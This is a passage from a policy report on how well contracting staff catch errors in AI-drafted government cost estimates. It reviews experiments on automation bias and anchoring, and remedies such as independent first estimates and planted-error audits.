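Two protests and one newspaper-style investigation cannot show whether the tools are mostly reliable, because very different error rates could produce the same number of publicly known errors. Suppose agencies used AI in 10,000 evaluations and 5 percent, or 500, contained a serious error. If outsiders noticed 2 percent of those errors and could prove a tenth of the ones they noticed, the public would learn of one. The public would also learn of one if agencies had used AI in only 1,000 evaluations and half contained a serious error. These figures are invented, but nobody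 has published real ones for how many evaluations use AI, how many of those contain serious errors, or what share of the errors outsiders notice and can prove.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Bid protests tend to reveal errors that hurt a specific bidder with the money to hire lawyers. An inflated estimate mainly hurts taxpayers, so it is less likely to prompt one. Journalists are more likely to examine a tool that threatens veterans' care than one that overestimates the price of a help desk.

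Bidders' own AI mistakes are much easier to find. Between May and October 2025, GAO published nine protest decisions noting that a filing contained invented citations or other false information, according to Washington Technology (2025). In September, it sanctioned a company called Oready by dismissing its protest. GAO wrote that Oready's citations had the "hallmarks" of language model output that nobody had adequately checked.

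Those decisions are evidence only about bidders, so they do not show that companies use AI more carelessly than contracting staff do. GAO's lawyers can check a legal citation in minutes and find that the case does not exist, but a company that suspects a made-up labor rate in an IGCE usually cannot see the estimate.

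## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch automated errors

VA said its staff had reviewed every contract cancellation, and DCSA said human evaluators had assessed its offers. The value of these assurances depends on how often reviewers notice mistakes. A search found no experiment in which contracting staff reviewed AI-drafted cost estimates with planted errors. The closest evidence comes from studies of people checking figures that an AI had supposedly extracted, doctors and recruiters using AI advice, and Dutch civil servants.

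### Checking figures against a table

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online participants a task much like checking the rates in an IGCE. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure next to each table was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them. They scored only the judgments on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

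Participants, who had the source on the same screen throughout, caught 82 percent of the errors in which the figure was misspelled or invented, and about 77 percent of those in which it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions.

The $95 rate in the help-desk estimate is a real rate, but for a different job. A reviewer who checks the source should usually notice the error if the rate is labeled "network engineer." If the label is "IT Specialist III," the reviewer has to know what that specialist does, which is closer to the task that most participants failed.

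Reviewers also rejected correct figures. One figure was right only because of a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. 21 percent of participants judged it correctly. People with a more negative view of AI were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through. All participants saw AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

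### Wrong advice from a chatbot or a simulated AI

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made a chatbot give wrong answers to some short reasoning problems. Its users scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reported that in one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling good answers from bad.

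Experts can also miss automated errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic accuracy was 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since only half of the first group's recommendations contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large.

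*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an even larger effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
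|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reviewers can do worse when their AI tool is more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 resumes for a software engineering job. Those with the more accurate AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is usually right. The same could happen in market research, because choosing suppliers from a list is a lot like sorting resumes.

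### Anchoring

A reviewer who doubts an AI's number may still adjust too little from it because of anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes a 1974 study by Tversky and Kahneman, who rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study in which even experienced legal professionals adjusted criminal sentences toward random numbers, which in one experiment came from dice they had rolled themselves.

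Researchers measure the pull of advice like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way toward advice on average, a weight of 0.3, and a study in which family doctors moved about 54 percent of the way toward an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

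Suppose a contracting officer would have estimated $62 an hour for the help desk but sees the AI's estimate of $95. If the officer moves 30 percent of the way from $62 to $95, the rate is $71.90 an hour and the total is $540,688, which is 16 percent too high. If the officer moves 54 percent of the way, the total is about $600,000, which is 29 percent too high. Either way, the file would look like evidence of good oversight, because it would show that a person reviewed the draft and lowered the rate.

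In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with predictions from a working AI tool. About half the predictions were very accurate and the rest had substantial errors. The AI's predictions influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' first estimates did.

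In about 7 percent of the AI-assisted estimates, a wrong prediction led an expert to abandon a correct answer. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25 percent cutoff for DNA sequencing. The rate would be higher if it covered only cases where the AI was wrong. But the experts were more accurate overall with the AI than without it, though practice could explain some of the gain. It can also be sensible to rely heavily on a good tool, so a shift toward its estimate is a problem only when that estimate is inaccurate.

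### Public officials

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people use predictions of teachers' performance that conflict with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first study (605 people) or the second (904 people), so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second study, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

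The third study repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

These are the best results on public officials, and they are somewhat reassuring. But they compare automated advice with a human expert's, and participants could have trusted both too much. For example, a contracting officer who accepts an inflated price of $95 from an AI as readily as from a colleague would overpay without showing automation bias by this measure.

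Lay people favored algorithmic advice in six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on it less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Reviewers can therefore also do harm by rejecting good figures.

Evidence from live government systems is mixed. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites an evaluation in which staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. London police using live facial recognition, however, judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

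### Remedies

Requiring reviewers to make their own estimate before seeing the AI's has the best support. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people over-rely on AI less often when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants made eight numerical estimates and saw an anchor either before or after the background information. Those who saw the anchor first moved about half of the way from it to the true value, while those who read the background first moved about two-thirds of the way. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper reports 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages imply about 0.79.

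For the help desk, the officer could write down an expected hourly rate before opening the AI's draft. This takes a few minutes for one rate but is impractical for a catalog of thousands of products. The AI's number may also still influence the officer, since the pathology experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier. The same precaution makes sense for a second AI model that checks the first, because language models also show anchoring, according to research cited in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025).

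Showing sources helps if it makes checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who reviewed long records of an AI agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A link to the contract line with the $95 rate would probably help more than a paragraph explaining why the rate is reasonable.

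A search found no experiment that tested planting known errors in reviewers' routine work, but two studies suggest how to do it. Beck and colleagues showed half their participants three wrong figures at the start, apparently without telling them the figures were wrong, and these participants were no better at catching later errors. Shaw and Nave found that people were far more likely to override bad advice when they had incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback on each answer. Beck and colleagues also offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10 percent, which had no meaningful effect. Feedback may therefore matter more than money, although the two studies used quite different tasks and rewards.

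Contracting officers seldom learn whether an estimate was right. An agency could plant 20 wrong rates a year in its estimates and tell officers afterwards which ones they had missed. This would give officers feedback and let the agency measure how often they catch such errors. The agency would have to remove every planted error before anyone used the estimate.

Training alone seems insufficient. The physicians in Pakistan were still misled after 20 hours of training, though without an untrained comparison group, it is unclear how much the training helped. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Experience reduced reliance on the AI in the mammogram and pathology experiments, but an agency cannot provide years of experience through a course. Another approach is to show users how reliable the tool is. Lahore University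 of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that began in January 2026 and gives physicians the AI's usual accuracy and color-coded confidence signals for each case. A search found no results from the trial yet.

The evidence for limiting caseloads is indirect. Time pressure did not make the pathology experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer caught more errors, after adjustment for other factors, but also rejected more correct figures. A lower caseload would have done little to help the GSA officer with 28,306 flagged prices. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

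### From online tasks to contracting offices

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks. Their online participants spend about a minute on each item and lose almost nothing by being wrong. A contracting officer knows the market better, can ask colleagues or compare offers, and has to sign the decision.

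These differences could matter a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies without automation bias used experts doing their own kind of work, and three others with such experts found much weaker evidence of it. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so its counts are approximate.)

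A trial in real clinics is also encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who did not. The physicians evidently did not copy the assessments wholesale, but this does not show that they would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

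Legal responsibility may improve reviewers' checking less than agencies assume. In *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024), participants chose job applicants from AI-based rankings. Those who looked up more information chose better, but neither reminding people of their responsibility nor explaining the AI's possible shortcomings changed that relationship. A reminder in an experiment is much weaker than the responsibility that comes with signing a contract. But the contracting officers who relied on the 4P tool had that responsibility, and many still accepted its results without the required analysis.

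Errors are also much more common in most of these experiments than they would be with a good tool. The physicians faced wrong recommendations in half their cases, while a contracting officer might see one bad rate in 50 estimates. Dell'Acqua's results suggest that the officer would pay less attention, so the experiments could overstate the share of errors a reviewer would catch in practice. The percentages therefore can't be used as catch rates for contracting officers, but given these results, an agency can't safely assume that its own catch rate is high without measuring it.

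### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that agencies can easily satisfy the first kind by having an official rubber-stamp the machine's decisions, that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases, and that none of the policies defines "meaningful."

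Green argues that a safeguard that does not work can also do harm, by giving officials and the public a "false sense of security" about a flawed tool and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it. OPM's reasoning on hiring carries this risk, because an official's independent review can exempt a tool from mandatory testing.

Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get the public's approval before using it. The proposal is for high-stakes decisions such as criminal sentencing, and public approval would be excessive for a tool that drafts help-desk estimates. Green also wrote before today's language models and relied heavily on studies of risk scores, which a judge cannot check against a source the way a contracting officer can check a labor rate. But the demand for evidence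 applies equally to contracting. An agency could meet it by planting errors in old estimates and counting how many its own staff catch.
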